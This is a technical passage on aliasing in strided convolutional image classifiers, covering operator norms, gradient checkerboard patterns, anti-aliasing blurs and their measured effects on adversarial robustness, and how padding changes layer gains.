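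With a 3 × 3 averaging filter at stride 2, constant brightness merges with three patterns that alternate from pixel to pixel: horizontal stripes, vertical stripes and the checkerboard. The filter's responses to these four patterns have magnitudes 1, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/9, so the largest gain for any mix of them is √(100/81)/2, or 5/9, compared with 1/2 for constant brightness alone. Counting the weights on each grid gives the same result. One of the nine weights falls on the first grid, two on each of the next two, and four on the last, so the gain is √(1 + 4 + 4 + 16)/9 = 5/9. The input pattern that this layer amplifies most is therefore a 2 × 2 tile, repeated across the image, with brightnesses in the ratio 1 : 2 : 2 : 4.

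For given filters, stride S lowers the operator norm by at most a factor of S compared with stride 1. The stride-1 output consists of S² interleaved strided outputs, each from a layer with the same operator norm, so the stride-1 layer's norm is at most S times that norm. Again with wrap-around padding, Singla and Feizi computed a norm of 15.9 for the first layer of their ResNet-18 at stride 1, so at its actual stride of 2 the norm must be between about 8 and 15.9.

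### The stem

The stem of ResNet-50 applies 64 filters of size 7 × 7 to three colour channels at stride 2. Here CS² = 12, so each frequency has a 64 × 12 block, and the layer's shape does not force a null space. Each filter merges four frequencies in each of three colours, but different filters can mix these twelve components in different proportions. If the mixtures differ enough, the 64 outputs before the nonlinearity determine all twelve components. Aliasing in the stem therefore need not destroy information, although later measurements suggest that the trained weights may leave some directions with very low gain.

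Even in a layer with many filters, fine stripes in the photograph can produce the same output in a single channel as a smooth change in brightness. Blurring before subsampling, which the next section covers, weakens the fine stripes first.

### A shortcut that skips three pixels in four

Where ResNet-50 halves its resolution, the input of a residual block differs in size from the output of its inner branch, so the block resizes the input with a 1 × 1 convolution at stride 2, called the shortcut, before adding the two. The first such shortcut turns 256 channels of 56 × 56 into 512 channels of 28 × 28.

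For this layer CS² = 1,024 and M = 512, so the counting rule gives a null space of at least 512 dimensions per output position. The true number is larger because a 1 × 1 filter that moves two pixels at a time reads only one of the four grids. Each block therefore consists of the 512 × 256 patch matrix followed by 768 columns of zeros. Whatever its weights are, the shortcut ignores at least 768 of 1,024 dimensions per output position, which adds up to 602,112 of the 802,816 numbers in its input. The counting rule is based only on the number of outputs, but when the stride exceeds the side of the filter, the number of inputs that the filters reach, Ck² per output position, sets a second limit.

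A 1 × 1 filter responds equally to every wave, so the shortcut merges four frequencies at equal strength. A checkerboard in an input channel has the same value at every pixel the shortcut reads, so it produces the same output as a constant with that value. The shortcut's operator norm is the same as at stride 1.

According to Achour and colleagues, no choice of weights can make this kind of layer orthogonal, which makes it an exception among common designs. It computes 512 outputs from 256 inputs at each position, so the outputs can't all be independent.

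*Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) describes a practical consequence for reconstructing an image from a network's internal features by gradient descent on the pixels. Only a quarter of the positions receive any gradient through the shortcut, and the reconstructions become noisy. They score relatively better when the network used to evaluate them also has strided convolutions, perhaps because both networks depend on the same kind of grid.

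### Pixels in one, two or four windows

The inner branch has three convolutions. In the torchvision library's ResNet-50, the first reduces 256 channels to 128 with 1 × 1 filters, the second applies 128 filters of 3 × 3 at stride 2, and the third expands the result to 512 channels. With one ring of padding, the 3 × 3 windows are centred on the pixels that the shortcut reads. Neighbouring windows overlap by one row or column, so the other pixels fall into more than one window.

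Suppose the weights are random and independent, with mean 0 and variance v. If one number in the input changes, each window that contains its pixel adds Mv to the expected squared gain. Away from the border, this gives the following values, with rows and columns counted from zero:

| Row, column | Windows | Expected squared gain | Read by the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| even, even | 1 | Mv | yes |
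| even, odd | 2 | 2Mv | no |
| odd, even | 2 | 2Mv | no |
| odd, odd | 4 | 4Mv | no |

The average is 2.25Mv, a quarter of the 9Mv that every pixel has at stride 1. Measured by length, the effect of a change at an odd, odd pixel is about twice that of the same change at an even, even pixel. The stem is much more uniform. Its 7 × 7 windows cover each pixel 9, 12 or 16 times, so the largest typical gain is only about a third above the smallest. A 2 × 2 or 4 × 4 filter would cover every pixel equally, because its side length is a multiple of the stride.

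All the pixels that the shortcut skips therefore still reach the block's output through the inner branch, and the 3 × 3 layer covers them more often than the pixels that the shortcut reads. But the inner branch first reduces 256 channels to 128, which removes at least 128 of 256 dimensions at each skipped pixel. With three skipped pixels per output position, the whole block ignores at least 384 of 1,024 dimensions per position for every image.

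The loss is larger near any one image, where the block is practically always linear. The shortcut can pass on at most 256 dimensions per output position and the 3 × 3 layer at most 128, so at least 640 of 1,024 are lost. By the counting rule alone, the block could have kept 512 dimensions, because it has 512 outputs per position. Some of the lost directions vary from image to image, because different images activate different ReLUs.

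Early versions of ResNet-50 put the stride in the branch's first 1 × 1 convolution instead. Both paths then use the same quarter of the pixels, and the other three quarters do not affect the block's output.

Each position in these hidden layers depends on a wide patch of the image, and neighbouring patches overlap heavily, so neither design discards three quarters of a photograph.

### Checkerboards in the gradient

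Uneven coverage also leaves a pattern in gradients. The gradient at a layer's input is the transpose of the layer matrix times the gradient at its output. If the output gradient is uniform, the input gradient of the 3 × 3 average at stride 2 has the tile pattern described above, with brightnesses 1 : 2 : 2 : 4.

Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, first studied the pattern in networks that generate images. These networks enlarge images with transposed convolutions, and their output had checkerboards even before training. The researchers traced the checkerboards to uneven overlap between filter positions, which occurs when the filter's width isn't a multiple of the stride. A network could learn weights that compensate for this, but in their experience networks struggled to do so completely. Odena and colleagues also trained image generators against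 a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. When the discriminator's first layer was a stride-2 convolution, the generated images had strong patterns that repeated every two pixels. With an ordinary convolution, the patterns were very mild. The discriminator affects the generator only through its gradients, which suggests that the gradients caused the patterns. *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) adds that the same process occurs in any image classifier with strided layers and affects the filters the classifier learns.

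A checkerboard can appear even when the windows cover every pixel equally. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 2 × 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1, applied at stride 2. Each pixel lies in exactly one window, yet the gradient of the summed output is −1 at one pixel in four and 1 at the rest. At stride 1 the filter applies every weight to every pixel, so the same gradient would be uniform. Uneven coverage makes some pixels more influential on average, but the pattern in a trained network also depends on how its weights differ between the grids.

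Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, looked for the pattern in whole ImageNet-trained networks from torchvision. They computed the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, set negative values to zero and averaged over many photographs. Neighbouring pixels had clearly different influence, in a regular checkerboard pattern. They then enlarged the odd-sized strided filters and the pooling window to even sizes, starting the new filter weights at zero, and retrained the networks on the object photographs of Caltech-101. The imbalance fell in every network they tested.

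The change lowered ordinary accuracy slightly. In a second task, Kim and colleagues trained the networks from scratch to tell whether a randomly placed 8 × 8 square in a photograph was black or red. The networks with even-sized filters learned much faster.

| Network | Caltech-101 accuracy, odd sizes | Even sizes | Epochs to 90% on the squares, odd sizes | Even sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 95.28% | 94.07% | 28.2 | 10.2 |
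| Wide-ResNet-101-2 | 95.14% | 94.09% | 28.0 | 14.2 |
| ResNeXt-101-32x8d | 95.58% | 94.75% | 21.8 | 8.8 |

Kim and colleagues suggest that uneven sensitivity works a little like dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and often improves accuracy. Their comparison changes several things at once. The larger filters have more weights, and the enlarged shortcut now reads every pixel, so the faster learning may not come from even coverage alone. A red or black square also changes a few pixels by a large amount, so a network that learns to detect it quickly isn't necessarily robust to faint changes.

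Herdt and colleagues studied the pattern in hidden layers, where it makes maps of a network's sensitivity hard to interpret. One of their methods leaves the network unchanged and averages the gradient over four one-pixel shifts at each strided layer after the first. This reduced the total variation of the gradient maps (how much neighbouring values differ) by 13.2% in an ordinary ResNet-50 and by 18.7% in an adversarially trained one, so adversarial training doesn't seem to remove the pattern. The percentages are only a rough measure of the pattern's strength, since averaging over shifts would also smooth noise unrelated to stride.

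The smoother maps were less faithful to the networks on a common test, which deletes the pixels that a map marks as most important and measures how much confidence in the correct class remains. For maps from DeepLift, a method related to the plain gradient, averaging the gradients raised this score by 16.2% across the ImageNet networks, meaning that the maps were worse at identifying the pixels that mattered. Herdt and colleagues saw a similar loss when they replaced the strided convolutions with smoother downsampling and trained the replacements to imitate the originals. They suspect that the original networks rely on some pixels more than others because of the stride. A gradient measures a network's sensitivity to very small changes, so a checkerboard in it shows real differences in sensitivity between pixels.

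Also averaging the four shifts in the forward pass, without retraining, lowered accuracy from 76.15% to 73.00% in ResNet-50 and from 73.29% to 53.25% in ResNet-34. The trained weights evidently depend on where the grid falls, much more in ResNet-34 than in ResNet-50.

An attacker might exploit this by concentrating a perturbation on the more sensitive pixels. Odena and colleagues raised this possibility in 2016 but said they had not investigated it. Kim and colleagues supported it with a linear approximation of the network, in which the effect of changing a pixel is proportional to that pixel's average gradient, but they didn't run an attack either. Their approximation also averages over many images. An attacker with access to the weights can compute the gradient for a specific image, which already includes any checkerboard, so knowing the grid would mainly help an attacker without that access.

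## Blurring before subsampling and its effect on robustness

Software that shrinks a photograph usually blurs it slightly first to reduce aliasing, in which fine stripes turn into coarse ones on the smaller grid. Most convolutional networks skip this step. Adding it reduces aliasing without changing the stride or the size of any output, so it is a useful way to test whether aliasing makes networks fragile. If it does, networks with a blur should be harder to fool.

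### What a blur removes

A common small blur replaces each value with a weighted average of itself and its two neighbours, using the weights (1, 2, 1)/4. It multiplies the amplitude of a wave that advances by an angle θ per pixel by (1 + cos θ)/2. Constant brightness is therefore unchanged, a wave with a period of four pixels is halved, and the alternating signal is removed. On the four-pixel ring, stride 2 alone turns (1, −1, 1, −1) into (1, 1), which looks like constant brightness. Blurring first gives (0, 0).

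For other waves, the blur is a compromise. After subsampling with stride 2, waves with a period of three pixels look the same as waves with a period of six. The blur still passes a quarter of the three-pixel wave, and it removes a quarter of the six-pixel wave, which the smaller grid could have represented correctly. A sharp cut-off avoids both errors. It splits the image into waves with a Fourier transform, deletes those with a period below four pixels in either direction, and transforms the rest back onto a grid half as wide and half as high. *Frequency Pooling* (2021) proves that downsampling in the Fourier domain is optimal for reconstructing the original signal. However, the cut-off is equivalent to a filter that spans the whole image and has negative weights, so it leaves ripples beside sharp edges.

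Subsampling still loses three quarters of each channel's dimensions with either filter, as the counting rule requires. Plain subsampling loses the skipped pixels, the sharp cut-off loses the fine waves, and the blur loses mixtures of fine and coarse waves. The filters do lower the gain, which is 1 in every direction that plain subsampling keeps. By the formula for merged frequencies, the blur followed by stride 2 has gains between 1/4 and 1/2 on a two-dimensional image, and the sharp cut-off has a gain of 1/2 for every wave it keeps. Both filters therefore halve the operator norm of the subsampling step. They don't give this protection against a change that is bounded per pixel, because if an attacker brightens every pixel by the same amount, the smaller image brightens by that amount too.

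### Shifts of one pixel

Azulay and Weiss (2018) found in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that moving a photograph by one pixel can drastically change a network's prediction, even when training includes data augmentation. Shifting the input of a layer with stride 1 and wrap-around padding only shifts its output, but with stride 2, a one-pixel shift makes the layer keep the results it would otherwise have skipped.

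In an example from *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019), max-pooling over pairs at stride 2 turns 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1. If the input moves by one pixel, the output becomes 1, 1, 1, 1. Zhang splits such a layer into a stride-1 operation and a subsampling step, with a blur between them. The output is then 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original input and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 for the shifted one. These two outputs are much closer to each other than the two without the blur.

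In a strided convolution, the blur comes after the ReLU because the ReLU creates new high frequencies. For example, it turns (1, 0, −1, 0), a pure wave of period four, into (1, 0, 0, 0), which contains the alternating signal (1, −1, 1, −1) at a strength of 1/4. A blur placed before the ReLU would not remove this signal.

Zhang measured how often a network assigns the same class to two shifted copies of an image. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a five-pixel blur raised this consistency by 2.1 percentage points. Blurs of two, three and five pixels raised ordinary accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points. Doubling the number of layers raised consistency by 0.6 points and accuracy by 1.2. Zhang didn't blur the strided convolution in the stem, because running it at stride 1 on the full image would take too much computation, so the gains come from blurring in the max-pooling and later layers. The five-pixel blur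 also reduced the average error on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added noise, fog, blur and other corruptions, from 60.6% to 58.1%.

Training on randomly shifted images can achieve much of the same effect as blurring. On CIFAR-10, a VGG network (a plain stack of convolutions and max-pooling) gave consistent answers for 88.1% of shifted pairs, and a seven-pixel blur raised this to 98.1%. Training on shifted images raised it to 96.6% without a blur and to 98.8% with one.

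Azulay and Weiss found that networks that blur before subsampling were stable mainly for images similar to the training set. For atypical images, a one-pixel shift still changed the answer up to 20% of the time. They suspect that the nonlinearities cause this. A ReLU on a coarse grid creates frequencies too high for the grid to represent, which immediately appear as lower frequencies that a later blur can't remove.

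A network can also alias without being sensitive to shifts. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, achieved perfect consistency under wrap-around shifts without blurring. For each input, their method keeps whichever of the four grids has the largest norm, so a shifted image leads to the same choice. The grid it keeps can still contain aliased frequencies.

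Insensitivity to shifts also does not protect a network from attack. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* proves this for a simple example, using the theory of infinitely wide networks. A linear classifier shows how it can happen. Suppose each image in one class has a single pixel of 1, each image in the other has a single pixel of −1, and all other pixels are 0. A linear classifier whose output never changes under shifts must weight all n pixels equally, so it can use only their sum. Changing every pixel by slightly more than 1/n reverses the sign of the sum, and this change has a Euclidean length of only about 1/√n. If the nonzero pixel always appeared in the same place, a classifier could use that pixel alone, and an attacker would need a change of length 1.

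### Smooth deformations and random noise

In *How Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Lose Spatial Information with Training* (2022), Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues went beyond shifts to study small, smooth deformations of an image, and compared their effect with that of random noise of the same size. They measured sensitivity as the mean squared change in a network's output, divided by the mean squared distance between its outputs for two different images. Among networks trained on CIFAR-10, the more accurate ones were less sensitive to deformations but more sensitive to noise, even when the training images were noisy.

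To explain this, Tomasini and colleagues trained simple networks on signals with two nonzero pixels. They trained a stride-1 network to detect whether the two pixels were closer than a given distance, and a network whose stride equalled its filter size F to detect whether they lay in the same block. The early layers of both networks learned nearly uniform positive filters, so each of these layers in effect averaged its window. The researchers predicted how sensitivity changes with A, the width over which a single input pixel has spread after k layers.

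| | Width A | Sensitivity to deformations | Sensitivity to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stride 1 | grows as √k | falls as 1/A², or 1/k | grows as A, or √k |
| Stride F | F^k | falls as 1/A, or F^−k | grows as A, or F^k |

At stride 1, a single pixel spreads into a wide, smooth bump that hardly changes when moved by one pixel. At stride F, the windows don't overlap, so moving a pixel matters only when it crosses into the next block, which happens with probability about 1/A.

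Noise accumulates because of the ReLU. Positive and negative noise values partly cancel, so the sum of n values typically grows only as √n. But on a background of zeros, the first ReLU removes the negative values, and the sum of the rest grows as n. For example, the average of 100 Gaussian noise values with standard deviation 1 typically lies about 0.1 from zero. After a ReLU, the average is about 0.4. Part of the noise is now a constant increase in brightness, which a blur does not reduce. Without the ReLU, the strided network's sensitivity to noise would not grow with depth.

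For a given width A, noise sensitivity grows at the same rate with and without stride, so pooling over a wide area explains the growth better than aliasing does. Stride matters because it increases A quickly. Four layers with F = 2 multiply A by 16, while a stride-1 network must become 256 times deeper for the same increase.

The trained networks followed these predictions through most of their layers. The effect of stride is harder to isolate because the two networks also had different tasks. The analysis also assumes layers without biases, which could subtract some of the accumulated brightness. It considers random noise, so it doesn't show how much damage a deliberately chosen change can do.

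### Filtered networks under attack

Zhang named adversarial robustness as a subject for later work. In *Aliasing coincides with CNNs vulnerability towards adversarial attacks*, Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2022) studied networks that adversarial training had made robust. They compared the output of each strided layer with an alias-free version of that output, and found less aliasing in the robust networks than in ordinary ones.

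Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, removed the aliasing by putting a sharp Fourier cut-off (FLC) into the downsampling layers of Preact-ResNet-18, a small residual network, which they trained normally on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unchanged images fell from 95.08% to 94.66%. Under projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks, accuracy rose from 7.15% to 10.00% with changes of up to 1/255 per pixel, and from 6.68% to 11.27% with changes of Euclidean length up to 0.5. Grabinski and colleagues called these gains marginal and argued that removing aliasing makes a network robust only when combined with adversarial training.

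The effect was much larger with a form of adversarial training that takes little computation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM produces an attack in one step by changing every pixel by the full permitted amount in the direction that increases the network's error. Networks trained on such images sometimes learn to resist this one attack but lose nearly all resistance to stronger ones, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 after FGSM training, for attacks of up to 8/255 per pixel. AutoAttack is a standard collection of strong attacks, and "stopped early" means training ended when accuracy under a multi-step attack began to fall.

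| Network | Downsampling | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preact-ResNet-18 | plain | 90.81% | 0.16% | 0.00% |
| | plain, stopped early | 82.88% | 11.82% | 3.76% |
| | blur | 86.24% | 1.33% | 0.06% |
| | sharp cut-off | 84.81% | 38.41% | 36.69% |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | plain | 86.67% | 1.64% | 0.09% |
| | plain, stopped early | 82.29% | 31.26% | 28.54% |
| | blur | 91.40% | 0.22% | 0.00% |
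| | sharp cut-off | 84.93% | 39.48% | 38.37% |

Zhang's blur, the one in the table, didn't prevent the collapse in either network. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, none of the networks collapsed and the differences were much smaller. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, accuracy was 11.13% with plain downsampling, 12.43% with the blur and 15.40% with the sharp cut-off. Without an attack, accuracy was 51.92%, 52.68% and 54.66%, respectively.

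On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with the sharp cut-off and FGSM training classified 63.52% of unchanged images correctly, and 27.29% under attacks of up to 4/255. An earlier FGSM-trained network without the cut-off reached 55.62% and 26.24%. The results table labels the attack AutoAttack in its caption but PGD in its column heading.

The sharp cut-off also changed the attacks. AutoAttack made mostly fine-grained changes to images when attacking the plain FGSM-trained network, but altered the broader structure of the image when attacking the FLC network.

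Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, modified the method to reduce the ripples that a sharp cut-off leaves. Their version, ASAP, first multiplies the frequencies by a smooth curve, the Hamming window. In each direction, a wave that advances by θ per pixel keeps a fraction 25/46 + (21/46)cos θ of its strength. This is almost the response of the blur (1, 2, 1)/4, so ASAP amounts to a small blur followed by a sharp cut-off. Waves just below the cut-off keep about half their strength, so the ripples should shrink but not disappear.

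With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the benefit of blurring depended on the network. Accuracy under APGD, an adaptive version of PGD, was averaged over five training runs. The table of results doesn't include the attack's size.

| Network | Plain | FLC | ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 72.49% | 74.17% | 75.06% |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 69.36% | 66.30% | 71.24% |
| Preact-ResNet-18 | 68.75% | 65.95% | 67.98% |
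| MobileNet-v2 | 75.55% | 77.65% | 78.24% |

Without an attack, the versions of each network differed in accuracy by less than half a percentage point. FLC removes aliasing completely, yet it made two of the four networks less robust.

On ImageNet, with changes of up to 1/255, the filters helped much more against FGSM than against APGD, a stronger attack. Replacing plain downsampling with ASAP raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 36.00% to 57.72% under FGSM, but only from 0.07% to 0.67% under APGD. Across five architectures, neither filter brought accuracy under APGD above 1.32%. Testing with FGSM alone would have greatly overstated the filters' protection.

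Grabinski and colleagues also repeated the experiment with FGSM training on CIFAR-10, three times for each network. The table gives the mean accuracy under PGD at 8/255, with its standard deviation, and the mean accuracy without an attack in brackets.

| Network | Plain | FLC | ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 21.14 ± 14.88 (78.85) | 32.23 ± 0.68 (79.77) | 32.65 ± 0.59 (79.59) |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 23.36 ± 16.35 (79.42) | 29.69 ± 11.81 (82.94) | 37.62 ± 0.24 (83.63) |
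| Preact-ResNet-18 | 32.52 ± 0.35 (77.92) | 33.15 ± 0.19 (79.99) | 33.20 ± 0.14 (79.91) |

### Does less aliasing cause robustness?

*Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks* (2022) makes the strongest causal claim, that structural changes to reduce aliasing make classifiers more robust without any special training. Combined with robust training, these changes improved results against attacks bounded in Euclidean length, with little or no loss against attacks bounded per pixel. This fits how a blur affects a single subsampling step, where it halves the largest gain in Euclidean length but still passes a uniform change in brightness in full. The fit may be a coincidence, since later weights and normalisation can scale the signal back up.

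In the experiments with FLC and ASAP, the large effects are on whether one-step adversarial training collapses, and aliasing alone doesn't determine this. The plain Preact-ResNet-18 had 0.16% accuracy under PGD in the 2022 paper but 32.52% in the 2023 paper, within one percentage point of the alias-free versions, although the two papers describe nearly the same training schedule. In the 2023 paper, the wide network with FLC varied so much across its three runs that one of them probably collapsed partially, even though the network's downsampling layers have no aliasing.

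A network can also become robust with ordinary strides. In the 2022 comparison, training on multi-step PGD attacks gave a plain Preact-ResNet-18 a robust accuracy of 40.35%, against 38.41% for FGSM training with the sharp cut-off. It took more than three times as long per epoch. (The comparison labels the attack AutoAttack, but the paper's main results give 38.41% as the figure for PGD.)

In another experiment from 2022, Grabinski, Jung and colleagues reintroduced aliasing by combining the filtered signal with the plain subsampled one, to see whether the network had lost useful detail. Robust accuracy barely changed, going from 38.41% to 38.30%. If aliasing itself made the network fragile, one would expect a larger drop, unless the network learned to ignore the aliased part.

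In networks that are already robust, the robustness may be what reduces aliasing. Adversarial training discourages strong responses to the fine patterns that many attacks use, and if a network barely responds to fine patterns, subsampling causes little aliasing. *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024) attributes a tendency toward high-frequency adversarial examples to the use of the same small filters at every position, a property that stride-1 layers also have.

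Aliasing seems to be at most a minor cause of vulnerability in ordinarily trained networks. Removing it can help one-step adversarial training, but not reliably. The effect of removing aliasing is also hard to separate from the effect of removing fine detail, because a sharp cut-off removes both. If applying the same cut-off in layers that don't subsample improved robustness as much, the loss of fine detail would be the better explanation.

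### The cost in fine detail

The drawback of blurring is clearest in image generators. Zhang added blurs to the downsampling and upsampling layers of a network that generates building façades from labelled plans, and measured how much neighbouring pixels differed in the images. The average difference was 7.80 for real façades and 7.48 for those generated without blurs. A three-pixel blur lowered it to 6.25 and a four-pixel blur to 5.84. Image quality generally held up with the three-pixel blur but declined with stronger ones.

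Classifiers usually lose less accuracy. When Grabinski, Jung and colleagues added only the high frequencies back to their FGSM-trained network, accuracy on unchanged images rose from 84.81% to 85.38%. The largest loss was in MobileNet-v2, a small network for mobile devices, which fell from 71.36% to 66.83% on ImageNet with ASAP, while ResNet-50 rose from 75.85% to 77.12%. The plain networks in this comparison used weights published with PyTorch, while the filtered ones were newly trained, so training may explain some of the difference in either direction.

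## Padding and the sensitivity of image borders

The exact gains in the earlier sections assume wrap-around padding. Most networks instead surround the image with zeros, and some copy nearby pixels outward. This choice affects only the windows that extend past the edge. Border pixels make up 1.8% of a 224 × 224 image, but 49% of the 7 × 7 maps at the end of ResNet-50.

### Five matrices for one filter

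If a filter with weights (a, b, c) is centred on each of four pixels in a line, x₁ to x₄, the first window extends one place to the left of x₁ and the last extends one place to the right of x₄. Replicate padding fills these places with copies of the border pixels, x₁ and x₄. Reflect padding mirrors the image about its border pixels, so it puts x₂ on the left and x₃ on the right. Without padding, the layer skips both windows.

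```
zeros        wrap-around   replicate         reflect            none

b c 0 0      b c 0 a       a+b c  0   0      b  a+c  0   0      a b c 0
a b c 0      a b c 0        a  b  c   0      a   b   c   0      0 a b c
0 a b c      0 a b c        0  a  b   c      0   a   b   c
0 0 a b      c 0 a b        0  0  a  b+c     0   0  a+c  b
```

The following table gives the matrices' gains for the filter (1, 1, 1). Its last column lists the sum of each matrix column, which is the number of times each pixel enters the output.

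| Padding | Gains | Uses of x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ |
|---|---|---|
| zeros | 2.62, 1.62, 0.62, 0.38 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| wrap-around | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| replicate | 3, 2.41, 1, 0.41 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| reflect | 3.16, 2.29, 0.87, 0 | 2, 4, 4, 2 |
| none | 2.24, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 2, 1 |

Reflect padding has the largest operator norm here. It turns (1, 2, 2, 1) into (5, 5, 5, 5), because the two middle pixels each count four times. It also has a null space, although the layer has as many outputs as inputs. For example, it maps (2, −1, −1, 2) to all zeros.

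In two dimensions, the counts along each axis multiply. A 3 × 3 filter uses an interior pixel nine times. It uses a corner pixel once without padding, four times with zero or reflect padding, and nine times with replicate or wrap-around padding. With reflect padding, the pixel diagonally inside the corner is used sixteen times. If the weights are random and independent, the expected squared gain for a change in one pixel is proportional to these counts, as it was for stride. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2021) traced such counts through whole networks with every weight set to 1, and found that the differences grow with depth. For example, two 3 × 3 layers with zero padding give a corner pixel 25 paths to the output and an interior pixel 81.

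Copying pixels can also make a layer amplify changes more than expected from its filter alone. Replicate padding by one pixel puts each corner pixel in four places in the enlarged image, so a change to that pixel alone doubles in Euclidean length before filtering. Reflect padding does the same to the pixel diagonally inside the corner. The filter can preserve this doubling in full. For example, a 3 × 3 filter whose only nonzero weight is a 1 in the top left corner shifts the image by one pixel vertically and horizontally. Its frequency response has magnitude 1 everywhere, but with replicate or reflect padding the layer has an operator norm of 2.

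For one-pixel padding on images at least four pixels wide, either kind of copying can also increase the layer's gain by a factor of at most 2. Wrap-around padding also puts each corner pixel in four places, but this doesn't increase the layer's gain. The layer's windows use every pixel once with each weight, so the shifting filter still has a gain of 1. The gain of the padding step alone is therefore an upper limit on how much padding increases the layer's gain, and the actual increase may be smaller.

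### Zeros and the peak of the frequency response

Zero padding never raises the norm in this way. If the four pixels sit on a ring of five and the fifth pixel is always zero, the window around x₄ includes that zero on its right, and the window around x₁ includes it on its left. Without the fifth output, this is exactly the zero-padded layer, so the layer's matrix is the 5 × 5 wrap-around matrix without its last row and column.

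Holding inputs at zero and dropping outputs can't increase a matrix's operator norm, so the zero-padded layer's norm is at most that of the larger wrap-around layer. The Fourier method gives the wrap-around layer's gains as values of the filter's frequency response at certain frequencies, so none of them exceeds the peak of the response over all frequencies. With several channels, the peak is the largest operator norm of the M × C block over all frequencies. Yi (2020), in *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers*, states this bound for any number of channels. A layer without padding drops more outputs, so its norm is at most that of the zero-padded layer.

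Designers of certified networks rely on the same fact. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) describes a layer that pads its input with zeros, applies a wrap-around convolution that preserves the Euclidean norm, and crops the result. Adding zeros leaves the norm unchanged and cropping cannot increase it, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 and the certificates remain valid.

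The operator norm with zero padding can exceed the norm with wrap-around padding at the same image size. On three pixels, the filter (1, −1) has an operator norm of 1.73 with wrap-around padding and 1.80 with a zero after the last pixel. The filter responds most strongly, by a factor of 2, to a signal that alternates from pixel to pixel. With wrap-around padding, three pixels can't fully alternate because the first and last are neighbours and would have the same sign. With zero padding, the signal can alternate along the whole line, though the border still keeps the norm below 2.

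Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, bound this gap. They start from an estimate of the wrap-around norm that avoids finding the gains of each block. At each frequency they multiply the block by its own conjugate transpose, which squares the gains, and repeat this so that the largest gain dominates. They then take the root of the summed squared entries and undo the squaring. The maximum over all frequencies never falls below the wrap-around norm, and it approaches the norm quickly as the number of iterations t grows (t = 1 means no squaring at all). For an n × n image, their theorem says that the norm of the zero-padded layer is at most this estimate times

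(1/(1 − α))^(1/2^t), with α = 2^t⌊k/2⌋/n

For a 3 × 3 filter and t = 1, the factor is 1.0045 at an image side of 224 and 1.18 at a side of 7. These values may be too small, because the proof uses a result about trigonometric polynomials in which α is twice the degree divided by n, and the polynomial here has degree 2^t⌊k/2⌋. That would double α and give factors of 1.009 and 1.53. With either value of α, the border has little effect on the norm for a large image but a considerable effect for a small one.

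On small maps, the estimate can loosen the bound more than the correction factor does. At t = 1, the estimate is the square root of the sum of squared entries, which can be up to 22 times the operator norm for a block with 512 rows and columns. Larger values of t would tighten it, but the theorem requires n to be greater than 2^t⌊k/2⌋. The cropping argument gives a bound with no correction factor. For a 3 × 3 filter, the exact wrap-around norm at a side of 8 bounds the norm of the zero-padded layer at a side of 7.

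Delattre and colleagues also propose a method that repeatedly convolves the filter with itself. On random 3 × 3 filters with up to 32 channels and 32 × 32 inputs, it was the most accurate method they tested. Power iteration, a common alternative that repeatedly multiplies a trial input by the layer, still underestimated the norm after 100 steps. This is a problem for certification because dividing a layer by too small a norm leaves its Lipschitz constant above 1.

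Some bounds do not depend on the image. The tensor-norm bound of Grishina and colleagues, which treats the filter weights as a four-dimensional array, holds for both zero padding and wrap-around padding. One step of the computation takes about as many operations as the layer has weights, CMk². The bound is never worse than Singla and Feizi's, which Yi showed also holds for zero-padded layers. The unit vectors in the calculation must be allowed complex entries even though the weights are real, because Grishina and colleagues found a case where using only real vectors gave a result smaller than the true norm.

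*Achieving Robustness in Classification Using Optimal Transport with Hinge Regularization* (Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues, 2021) uses an estimate that takes less computation and is based on the patch matrix. With zeros at the border, copying the windows of a k × k filter lengthens an image by slightly less than a factor of k on average, because border pixels lie in fewer windows. For a 3 × 3 filter and an image n pixels on a side, the average factor is 3 − 2/n, which is 2.99 for n = 224 and 2.71 for n = 7. The researchers point out that this average is not a bound, because a change confined to the centre of the image still grows by the full factor of 3.

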